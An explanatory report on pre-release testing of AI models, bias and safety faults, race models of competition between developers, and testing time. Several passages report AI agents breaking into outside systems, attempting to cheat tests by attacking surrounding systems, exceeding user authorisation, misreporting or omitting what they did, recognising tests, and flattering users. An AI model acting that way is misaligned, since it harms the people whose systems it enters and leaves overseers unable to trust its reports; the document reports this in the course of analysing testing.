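# Biased and unsafe AI models from fast-moving developers, and the limits of testing before release

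## How a model is built, tested and released

General-purpose AI models are programs that learn patterns from very large amounts of text, images and sound, and can do many kinds of work, from answering medical questions to writing code. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and several Chinese companies build the best-known models and compete to release better versions. Most people use these models through chatbots such as ChatGPT or Claude. By early 2026, at least 700 million people were using the leading systems every week, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the research by more than 100 experts. Developers test each model before releasing it, but the tests sometimes miss faults. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users.

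A model's output is biased if it treats groups or viewpoints differently without a relevant reason, or if it slants a contested issue. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 includes an example from a standard test. Two people, aged 78 and 22, organise a book club, and the model has to say which of them was forgetful. The question contains no evidence either way, so a model that picks the 78-year-old is relying on a stereotype.

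An output is unsafe if it harms someone or helps someone do harm. For example, a chatbot's output is unsafe if it tells a person in despair that hurting themselves is a good way to cope. An output can be both biased and unsafe. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) lists the risk that models that process audio will guess a speaker's criminal history from their voice. Such a guess could be based on little more than an accent, and a landlord who believed it might turn the speaker away.

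### From training data to a candidate

Developers start by collecting text and other material, much of it from the internet, then remove duplicates and filter out some of the harmful content. Next, they pre-train the model on billions or trillions of examples, from which it gradually learns how words, images or sounds relate to one another. According to Bengio and colleagues, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but does not yet behave like an assistant. OpenAI found that most of the effective testing and correction came after pre-training, because filtering the data cannot deal with harms that depend on nuance and context.

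Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's explanation of the withdrawn update, describes the procedure. Developers first train the model on examples of ideal answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model answers prompts, reward signals score the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Separate signals may measure whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, and whether users like it. The signals developers choose and the weight they give each one shape how the finished model behaves.

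OpenAI often tries many small adjustments separately and then merges them into one updated model. Testers can see how the adjustments act together only in the merged model, which doesn't exist until late in the process.

During training the developer saves versions of the model, called checkpoints or snapshots, and eventually one becomes the candidate for release. The testing window runs from when testers first get access to a near-final version until the model's public release. Tests on earlier checkpoints help the developer find and fix faults, but their results can go out of date. When OpenAI tested how GPT‑4o handled questions about a speaker's personal traits, an early version responded correctly 60% of the time and the released version 84%. Further training had improved the model in this case, but it can also make a model worse.

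### The kinds of test and what they yield

**Fixed question sets** are stored lists of prompts that a developer gives to each new version of a model, often using another AI model to grade the responses. The developer can then compare the failure rate, the share of responses that show a given fault, with that of the previous model. Anthropic sends its models harmful requests from 16 policy areas in seven languages. Fable 5.1 gave a harmless response to 94.67% of them, compared with 96.34% for the previous release, Claude Opus 5. Most of the gap came from questions about illegal drugs, so the developer knows where to look for the problem.

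The same figure is a poor guide to how often users will encounter problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the company built its main question sets around cases its existing models were handling badly, so the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. Tests that use single questions also miss faults that develop gradually over a conversation. To test for these, Anthropic's policy experts write a character with aims and tactics, and a second Claude model plays that character as the user. The tested model passes only if it behaves appropriately throughout the conversation.

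In **expert spot checks**, staff who know the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for model behaviour, talk with the candidate model without a set list of questions and report how it feels to use. OpenAI informally calls these sessions "vibe checks". They can catch a fault that no written question tests for, but they produce opinions, which are hard to defend when the model's test scores are good.

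In **red-teaming**, testers deliberately try to make a model produce harmful outputs. For GPT‑4o, OpenAI engaged more than 100 outside red-teamers who together spoke 45 languages. Ten of them started on early checkpoints, and by the last of four phases 65 were testing final candidates in the phone app. In one recording from the tests, the model shouts "No!" and continues in a voice like the tester's. OpenAI had not intended the assistant to have this ability, so it trained the model on a few approved voices and added a separate program that cuts off speech in any other voice. Red-teaming produces examples of what can go wrong but little information about how often it will. OpenAI turned many of its red-teamers' findings into fixed tests, which can measure how often the problems occur.

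**Dangerous-capability tests** measure how much a model could help a determined person do harm, especially by building biological weapons or attacking computer systems. Some are question sets that biologists help write. Others are uplift trials, in which novices attempt a task with the model's help and testers judge how much it contributed. Developers often test a version without safeguards, because refusals would hide what the model can do. They then use the results to judge whether the model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new kind.

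**Small trials on real users**, or A/B tests, come late in the process. The developer gives the candidate model to a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between two side-by-side answers, and how much they use it. OpenAI runs its safety checks before these trials. A/B tests give evidence of what people like, and OpenAI concedes that people sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer. Developers also ask selected customers for their views. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that nearly 200 early-access partners tried the model before its release.

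A newer method falls between the question set and the live trial. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes taking recent conversations from users who allow this use of their data, removing the old model's last answer and having the candidate model write a new one. Counting the faults in the new answers gives an estimate of how common each will be after release. The accompanying paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), reports that when a fault's frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after release, the simulation had correctly predicted the direction of the change in 92% of cases. The method cannot replace red-teaming, because very rare faults seldom appear in a sample of ordinary conversations.

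### What can stop a launch

A test protects users only if someone acts on a bad result. In May 2025, OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a launch. They dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, though the company also tested answers to high-stakes questions about suicide and health. Dangerous-capability tests and red-teaming could also block a launch, but OpenAI ran the capability tests only for potentially frontier models, and red-teaming only for those models and risky new product features. It used tests for hallucination (confident false statements) and deception more to track progress. General question sets, spot checks and A/B tests informed the decision but could not block a launch on their own. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, the excessive flattery that forced the withdrawal, and did not mention bias among the problems that could block a launch.

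In the same account, OpenAI committed to treating hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence was qualitative. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*, from October 2025, added emotional reliance on the chatbot and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the company's standard tests. OpenAI first published dedicated tests for users under 18 in August 2026. Faults on the standard list are measured before each release, but listing a fault does not by itself set how bad a score must be to block a release.

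Developers' most formal rules cover dangerous capabilities. METR, an external evaluator that tests companies' AI models, compared the published safety policies of twelve developers in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine set out conditions for halting a deployment. The most common concerns were biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Only Cohere's and NVIDIA's policies listed unlawful discrimination as a risk, and neither set conditions for halting a deployment. A biased model could therefore be released under most of these policies without triggering any condition that would halt it.

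When a model crosses a threshold, the developer can usually still release it after adding protections. OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level in its policy, for cyberattack ability, and released it widely in September 2026 with stronger safeguards and monitoring. In April 2026, after tests showed that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown security flaws by itself, Anthropic released it only to a small number of partners for defensive work, although its policy did not require the restriction.

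Some developers now run checks on a model before their own staff can use it. Anthropic held a 24-hour review to check that Mythos Preview would not damage the company's systems before opening an early version to wide internal use. OpenAI introduced a blocking test for the same purpose with Astra.

Once a developer decides to release a new model, it can switch every user to it within a day or two, or use a staged release, giving the model to a few users first and then to more as evidence comes in. If a fault appears, the developer can restore the earlier version, which is called a rollback. Staged release and rollback do not work the same way for an open-weight model, because anyone can download, run and alter its parameters, and the developer cannot recall copies already on other people's computers.

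For a major launch, the developer usually publishes a system card, which reports the tests it ran on the model and their results. System cards are the main public record of pre-release testing, and the company that wants to sell the model writes them. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long. Anthropic ran most of the tests in it, with contributions from external evaluators including METR.

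### The model and the product around it

A chatbot is a model with many other parts built around it. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software. One of the simplest parts of such a system is the system prompt, the standing instructions that the developer places before every conversation. The developer can rewrite it without retraining any model.

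A system prompt can greatly affect how safely a model behaves. In Anthropic's simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately throughout in 60% of conversations without a system prompt and 94% with a nearly final version of the prompt for Anthropic's own chatbot. The margins of error are wide (14 and 7 percentage points), but the two ranges do not overlap. Someone who uses Fable 5.1 in another company's app may get behaviour closer to the lower figure unless that company adds protections, as Anthropic advises. The prompt made no clear difference in conversations about elections (90% without it, 88% with it).

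Anthropic's reviewers had also noticed that the model tended to accept that self-harm relieves difficult feelings, even while discouraging it. Before launch, the company added a line to the prompt to counter this, which partly corrected the behaviour in the chatbot but left the tendency in the model.

Other faults lie entirely in the product. OpenAI trained Astra to apply stricter limits on subjects such as sexual content and eating disorders when a user is known or predicted to be under 18, and it tested the model with those protections in place. If the product has no age check, or the check mistakes a fifteen-year-old for an adult, the model won't apply those limits, and the earlier tests can't detect the problem. Similarly, the language model in an image tool may refuse to describe a real person undressed, while the attached image generator draws the picture because nobody has put a filter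 between the two.

Testers therefore need to examine both the model and the finished product. OpenAI runs its main safety tests on Astra without the product's safeguards, so that a filter cannot hide a weakness in the model. Testers can find a missing filter or a careless system prompt only by testing the product as users will get it.

### Updates and new features

A product keeps changing after launch, often under the same name. Between May 2024 and May 2025 OpenAI made five major updates to GPT‑4o in ChatGPT, each with new post-training aimed at the model's personality and helpfulness. It did not announce the April 2025 update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. Afterwards the company concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". Its default model of 15 August 2025 had changed again by 3 October, and this time OpenAI published test results for the two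 versions side by side.

By late 2026 separate reports on small changes had become routine. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* lists an October update to two existing models, a new version of the image tool and a new version of GPT-Live, each with its own card or entry. Within four weeks of publishing the Astra card, OpenAI had corrected a set of health scores that came from a wrongly configured test, and had added two smaller models and a section on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. Dots gave a model that was already public a new way to act on a user's behalf.

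## Why competing developers release early, and when they hold back

A developer that spends another month testing a model may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. Researchers study this pressure with race models, simplified games in which each competitor chooses how much speed to give up for safety. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman presented the best-known one for AI in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). They modeled a race to build the first very powerful AI, but they note that the same mathematics can describe other contests in which finishing first brings a large advantage.

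### A race in which safety costs speed

In the game, *n* teams compete. Each has a capability *c*, its skill at building AI, which is a random number between 0 and a maximum *μ*. Each team then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. A team with capability 0.8 and safety 0.5 scores 0.3, so it loses to a less skilled team with capability 0.6 and safety 0.2, which scores 0.4.

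The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' precautions make no difference. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* is the level of enmity. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own choice. Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, and that one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *se* more to the team than letting an equally careful rival win, so it gains *εse*/*μ*. But the team was already going to win one time in *n*, and those wins are now riskier, which lowers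 its expected payoff by *ε*/*n*. The gain and the loss are equal when *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If *μ*/(*en*) is 1 or more, every team takes full precautions.

If two teams with *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1 both take full precautions, each wins half the time, nothing goes wrong, and each has an average payoff of 0.5. If team A then cuts its safety to 0.9, it wins 59.5% of races and its AI works in 90% of those, so its payoff rises to about 0.54 while team B's falls to about 0.41. B does better by cutting too, then A cuts again, and they stop only when both reach 0.5. A team that then dropped to 0.4 would lower its own payoff from 0.25 to about 0.24. Each team ends up with half its original payoff, and the chance of a disaster has risen from zero to 50%.

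### Rivals, hostility and information

More teams make the race more dangerous in this version. A team with many rivals seldom wins, so it loses little by making its wins riskier, but it gains as much as before from cutting precautions. With five teams instead of two, safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. Lower enmity between teams makes the race safer. If two teams each regard a rival's success as half as good as their own, both take full precautions.

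When teams know their own capability but not their rivals', weaker teams cut safety more. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the strongest team always wins and only has to move fast enough to deter the runner-up. To overtake a leader who is ahead by *Δ*, the runner-up would have to set its own safety *Δ* below the leader's. That stops being worthwhile once the leader's safety is down to *Δ*/*e*, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams. At full enmity (*e* = 1), a leader who is ahead by 0.2 therefore sets its safety at only 0.2, and one who is ahead by 0.6 sets it at 0.6.

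The formulas give these chances of disaster when *μ* = 1:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own, a result that surprised Armstrong and colleagues. They also found that although more teams usually increase the danger, they can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters far more than cutting corners. With *μ* = 5 and enmity of 0.5, the risk is 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely beats four others.

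Companies that sell chatbots are closest to the right-hand column because they publish benchmark scores with each launch. In that column, safety depends on how far ahead the leader is, and the danger is greatest when the race is close.

### How well the assumptions fit

The score *c* − *s* means that every precaution slows a team down. Later work often kept this assumption. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates it, and *To regulate or not* (2019) gives careful teams an extra cost as well as a slower pace.

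OpenAI's experience with GPT-6 Astra only partly supports this idea. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test the company then built, with very hard tasks and a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, attempted such attacks in 56% of trials. Astra never did, although it was more capable. Astra also refused 91.5% of disguised requests for help with cyberattacks, while Sol refused 59%.

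Safety and capability improved together on these tests, but the work took time. OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks, held back a large training run until 28 August and delayed parts of Astra's release. It also warned that the new safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. The improvement may also be narrower than it appears from OpenAI's figures. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, later found that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

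Precautions differ in how much they delay a launch. Anthropic could add a line about self-harm to its chatbot's system prompt without retraining anything, whereas another month of red-teaming delays a launch by a month unless it can run alongside other work. Some precautions also make a product less useful. In a statement quoted in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026), Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a "trade-off" in which a model trained to stay strictly within its task may give up too easily when it meets an obstacle.

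The race model also covers only a single race. Chatbot developers release new models every few weeks or months, and a company that falls behind in one round can catch up in the next. A company that comes second loses some customers and revenue, which is closer to the model's low-enmity case than to its high-enmity case and should leave more room for caution.

Armstrong and colleagues err in the other direction when they set the payoff for a disaster at 0 for everyone, so that a careless winner suffers as much as anyone else. But a chatbot that stereotypes job applicants or encourages self-harm mostly hurts its users and the people they deal with. If the developer bears only a small part of that harm, it has less reason to be careful than the model implies.

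*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the race to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most things people can. In this model, a big prize for the winner makes waiting unattractive, so competitors deploy early however large the shared catastrophe would be. The result depends on both the prize and the harm being shared, so it may not apply to most chatbot faults, which harm particular people who can complain, sue or switch to a competitor.

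### What rewards caution

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield observe in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that competition doesn't drive safety to zero in most industries. Customers avoid products they believe are dangerous, and a company with a bad safety record loses its reputation. Courts can make it pay for the harm it causes, and regulators can fine it or keep its product off the market. Where these pressures work, a careful company can earn more than a careless one, and the penalty for safety in the race model shrinks or disappears.

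Customers, liability and regulation can all push developers towards safety, but each has limits. Customers can reward safety only if they can recognise it. Liability works poorly when victims can't trace the harm to the product, or when the damage exceeds what the company could pay. Regulators need expertise and must keep up with the technology. Askell and colleagues conclude that developers may invest less in safety than society would want, and suggest that cooperation between companies could make up the shortfall.

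Reputation and customer choice give a developer a stronger motive to fix an obvious fault than a hidden one, even if the hidden one does more harm. When ChatGPT began flattering its users in April 2025, they could see the fault in their own conversations. But a job applicant whom a model marks down because of her name usually can't see her score or those of other applicants. She is therefore unlikely to know she has grounds to complain, and the employer may have no reason to change supplier.

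Askell and colleagues argue that companies are more likely to cooperate when they trust one another, share the gains, and would share the losses if everyone cut corners. It also helps if a company loses little when a partner breaks the agreement and gains little by breaking it first. These last two conditions are hard to meet when a rival can win customers with a single launch. Press reports that OpenAI cut some testers' time from months to days fit the race model better than the cooperative one.

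### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Two leading developers have safety policies that take competitors' actions into account. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, which covers severe risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The clause allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

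OpenAI's stated reason is that a rival's unprotected model would already have raised the danger to the world, so OpenAI's own safeguards could do less to reduce it. This makes sense for a capability that criminals could get elsewhere. It makes less sense for harms that grow with the number of users, because a second unsafe model would harm more people. OpenAI must keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, but that minimum falls whenever the rival weakens its own. This resembles the two-team example, but with a limit on how far each cut can go.

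The same revision removed persuasion from the risks the framework tracks. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune (2025) that this was a mistake and wondered whether OpenAI was "simply focused on chasing revenues". An anonymous safety researcher found it reasonable to handle the problem through the terms of service, partly because persuasion is hard to measure before release. If the researcher is right, more testing time would do little to reduce this risk without better tests.

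Anthropic went further in February 2026. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, committed the company to pausing if its models' capabilities outpaced its protections. The revision dropped that unilateral commitment. It separated the measures Anthropic would take alone from those it thought the whole industry should adopt, and added regular public reports on risk. Anthropic would still consider a delay if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

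Anthropic argued that a careful developer that stopped alone would let those with the weakest protections set the pace, and would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Fudan University has published a summary of a proposal for an international pause that makes much the same argument: a laboratory that stops alone falls behind technically and commercially without making the world safer. The argument is plausible, but convenient for a company that earns its money by releasing models. It also has little bearing on short delays, since a developer can wait a few weeks and still compete.

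Neither change directly affects bias, which the two policies didn't cover in the first place.

### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reports that people expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that the model would have powered both ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

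Internal tests had shown that GPT-6.1 Astra was more likely than its predecessor to go beyond what a user had authorised, and less reliable in reporting what it had and hadn't done. The problems compound each other, because a user who gets a false report can't tell that the model has overstepped. OpenAI told CBS News that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (*OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*).

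In this case, the testing window was long enough for OpenAI's existing tests to reveal the faults, and the company acted on the results. Andrea Baronchelli, a complexity scientist at City St George's, University of London, supported the decision in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, but observed that the published information didn't show how likely the model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford warned in the same collection that training the model to pass the tests it had failed might not remove the underlying problem.

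OpenAI kept the base model for later versions. It published a system card for a smaller model, GPT-6.1 Terra, on 26 October, and one for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports from the later card that both 6.2 models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether they followed their instructions and their developer's intentions. However, they were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles they knew about when reporting on their work.

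That is close to one of the faults that stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The new models may have had it to a much smaller degree, and leaving out an obstacle may matter less than falsely describing an action. Without comparable scores for the cancelled model, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI fixed the problem or accepted more of it the second time. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested, so a good score is weaker evidence than it used to be.

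### Anthropic's delays

By early September 2026, Anthropic had also made temporary changes to its pace of development. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that the changes were a good first step. But he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier", and thought companies still lacked serious preventative controls to put in place during the extra time.

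On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced further delays in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic had put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to work on security and alignment. Amodei wrote that no particular incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also stopped general releases of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it planned to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on making AI more capable. Smaller research projects continued.

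The pause on general releases holds back a finished model, which can give testers more time with the version people will use. A delay to pre-training comes months before there is a model to test. It gives Anthropic time to prepare, but lengthens the testing window only if the company doesn't make up the lost weeks at the end. The effect on the wider race looks small. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the training delay would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

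### What made holding back affordable

When OpenAI cancelled the model, a strong predecessor was already on sale. The company had released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks earlier, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called it the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna had followed the week before the cancellation. Customers therefore missed only an upgrade. In the terms of the race model, OpenAI could choose more safety because missing a launch meant losing only part of its position.

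Keeping the base model reduced the cost further, because OpenAI could return to post-training without repeating pre-training. The faults also gave the company a commercial reason to wait, since businesses won't want an agent that uses accounts without permission and then misreports what it did. Safety and quality therefore largely coincided for this model. That isn't true of a model that agrees with users too readily, because some users prefer it.

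Earlier incidents made a release riskier than usual for OpenAI. Kobie lists several in which its agents had broken into outside systems, including an Australian health statistics site, and had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users. Another incident, involving a model that OpenAI knew to be worse, would have been hard to defend. According to The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026), the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic had also both called for slower development that month. Those calls may have eased the fear that the main rival would speed up.

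Holding back still had drawbacks. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, reports that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models, and that the news came just before OpenAI's annual developer conference. Some people suspected a publicity stunt, since a model too dangerous to release sounds impressive. Jackson doubts this because investors seemed to be reacting badly to talk of safety problems.

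Jackson mainly objects to leaving such decisions to private companies. Jackson adds that the companies trailing the leaders (Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, the AI business that includes xAI) have huge incentives to push past safety concerns. A company without a recent success has more to gain from an early launch and less to fall back on if it waits. OpenAI and Anthropic held back when they had strong models on the market, so their decisions are poor evidence of what a developer would do if it could lose its place among the leaders by launching late.

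## How much testing time there is before a release

OpenAI gave testers up to six months with GPT-4 before releasing it in 2023, but some testers had only a few days with o3 in April 2025. The Financial Times reported both figures that month, and its sources attributed the change to OpenAI's wish to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. Developers report their testing periods inconsistently, so the information comes from press reports, system cards and evaluators' accounts.

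### The record since GPT-4

In 2024, OpenAI ran a new set of tests for catastrophic risks on GPT-4o in a single week. Three people familiar with the work told the Washington Post that safety staff felt pressure to finish before the May launch date set by the company's leaders. Before the tests began, OpenAI had already invited employees to a launch party, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*. A member of the company's preparedness team, which deals with these risks, said staff had completed all the tests but the compressed schedule was "just not the best way to do it".

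OpenAI's spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners", though she acknowledged that the launch was stressful. Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week* (2024) adds that OpenAI held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work, and had started "dry runs" some weeks before the launch. The single week was only part of the testing, because outside red-teamers had started work on early checkpoints.

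The report on o3 has more sources. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) says the Financial Times spoke to eight people, and City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* says some testers had less than a week. METR gave a similar account under its own name. Briefly's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, a digest of a TechCrunch story, quotes METR's statement that it tested the model "in a relatively short time" and only with simple agent scaffolds. A scaffold is the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through a task in many steps. METR expected that more effort would have produced higher scores.

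Anthropic has also given outsiders little time. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) surveyed published evaluation reports and found that external evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deceptive behaviour, and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Sonnet 4.5. These figures come from Anthropic's system cards rather than anonymous sources.

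The time METR gets with OpenAI's models before release has varied. It received an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 a week before the model's release in February 2025. It had GPT-5 four weeks before release that August, according to Longterm Wiki's *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5*. METR (2026) published its findings on GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, and the model became public on 9 July, according to Enterprise DNA's *GPT-5.6 Sol Is Out. What Safety Testing Revealed*, so METR must have had it at least 13 days before the public did. Later in July, some testers told Axios that they were getting days instead of the weeks they once had (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*).

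| Model and release | Testing window | Reported by | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2023 | Up to six months | Financial Times, through The Decoder and City AM | Anonymous sources; unclear how much of the time was on near-final versions |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | One week for catastrophic-risk tests | Washington Post, through The Decoder and Washington Examiner | Three anonymous sources; an OpenAI representative confirmed the compressed schedule |
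| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | One week, on an earlier checkpoint | METR | First-hand |
| o3, April 2025 | Days, for some testers less than a week | Financial Times, through The Decoder and City AM | Eight anonymous sources; METR's account fits |
| Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5, 2025 | One week or less for external evaluators | Charnock and colleagues | Taken from Anthropic's system cards |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Four weeks for METR | Longterm Wiki | Second-hand account of METR's own report |
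| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | At least 13 days for METR | METR and Enterprise DNA | Worked out from two publication dates |
| Unnamed models, July 2026 | Days instead of weeks | Axios | Some testers' accounts, with no models named |

The fall from six months to a few days probably overstates the change. The figure for GPT-4 is a maximum for the whole testing period, while the week for GPT-4o covers one group of tests, and several of the later figures apply only to outside testers. GPT-5 is also an exception to the trend. Still, no recorded testing period since 2024 comes close to six months. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent checks on AI companies, likewise found that external evaluators had rarely received access more than a few weeks before a launch.

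Six months of testing would now last longer than the gap between some successive flagship models, such as the 11 weeks between GPT-6 Astra's release and the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra. A developer that tested every version for that long would have finished models waiting to be released.

Most of these figures concern dangerous capabilities or safety in general. None of the reports gives a separate figure for the time testers spent looking for biased outputs.

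### The developers' case for short windows

OpenAI told the Financial Times that automation had made its testing more efficient, and that the checkpoints it tested were nearly identical to the models it released. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. This is partly convincing, because automated question sets run quickly and most results from a checkpoint will still hold if little changes afterwards.

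How much a model changes between the tested checkpoint and release varies. A former technical employee of OpenAI told the newspaper that relying on checkpoints was bad practice. That objection applies to GPT‑4o, whose answers about speakers' personal traits improved considerably between an early version and the released one. If OpenAI tests a checkpoint before merging its adjustments, the tests also miss any fault that the merge causes. A developer could answer the objection by rerunning a sample of tests on the final model and publishing both sets of scores. Without those scores, outsiders can't check the claim that the two versions are "nearly identical".

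GPT-4 offers a rough test of the argument from automation. Windows Central cites a person familiar with the work who said that testers discovered some of the model's dangerous capabilities only two months into testing. A testing period of a few days would have ended long before then. OpenAI could fairly reply that testers in 2023 were still inventing their methods, and that a ready-made test might find the same capabilities in hours today.

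That reply works for capabilities that testers already know how to measure. A new kind of capability needs a new test, and AI has so far been little help in designing one. METR asked models to devise evaluations for its researchers, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

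Some existing tests are also slow. To find out what a determined person could get from a model, testers may need to fine-tune it, which means training it further on specialised data. OpenAI had committed to such tests for misuse such as developing biological weapons, but the Financial Times reported that it had run them only on older, less capable models. OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini mentioned a fine-tuned GPT-4o solving one biological task but gave no such result for newer models. The company replied that no standard required fine-tuning and that it followed best practice and documented what it did. The published results still did not show what o3-mini would do after fine-tuning.

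A short testing period is therefore easier to defend for a small update to a familiar model than for a model with new capabilities. But companies have the most reason to launch models with new capabilities quickly.

### What testers can do in a week, three weeks and a month

With three weeks or less, evaluators mostly use existing tools. Charnock and colleagues list public benchmarks, shared prompt collections and basic red-teaming. These can expose obvious weaknesses and show roughly how capable a model is. Evaluators usually lack the time to design new tests, adapt old ones, build a scaffold that suits the model or rerun tests that failed. One week probably allows a single pass through the existing tests. Three weeks may leave time to investigate the most unusual results, but seldom enough to develop a new method for explaining them.

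The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days, or four calendar weeks, as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues expect that to be enough time for evaluators to design tests for the particular model, debug them and repeat them often enough to reduce the effect of chance. More time lowers the risk of missing a dangerous capability. It also lowers the risk of a false alarm, because evaluators can check a surprising result before reporting it.

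METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, in November 2025 shows why debugging matters. METR first estimated that the model had a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person 2 hours 42 minutes. When staff examined failed attempts by an earlier checkpoint, they found that some tasks were faulty because the instructions were ambiguous or the model lacked a required tool. Without seven of these tasks, the estimate rose 28%, to 3 hours 28 minutes.

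The correction didn't change METR's conclusion, because the margin of error already ran from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes and both estimates were far below the level METR considered dangerous. The same correction could have changed the conclusion for a model close to a threshold. METR also tried other scaffolds, including OpenAI's own, but for technical reasons couldn't run them on exactly the same tasks, so that comparison was only approximate.

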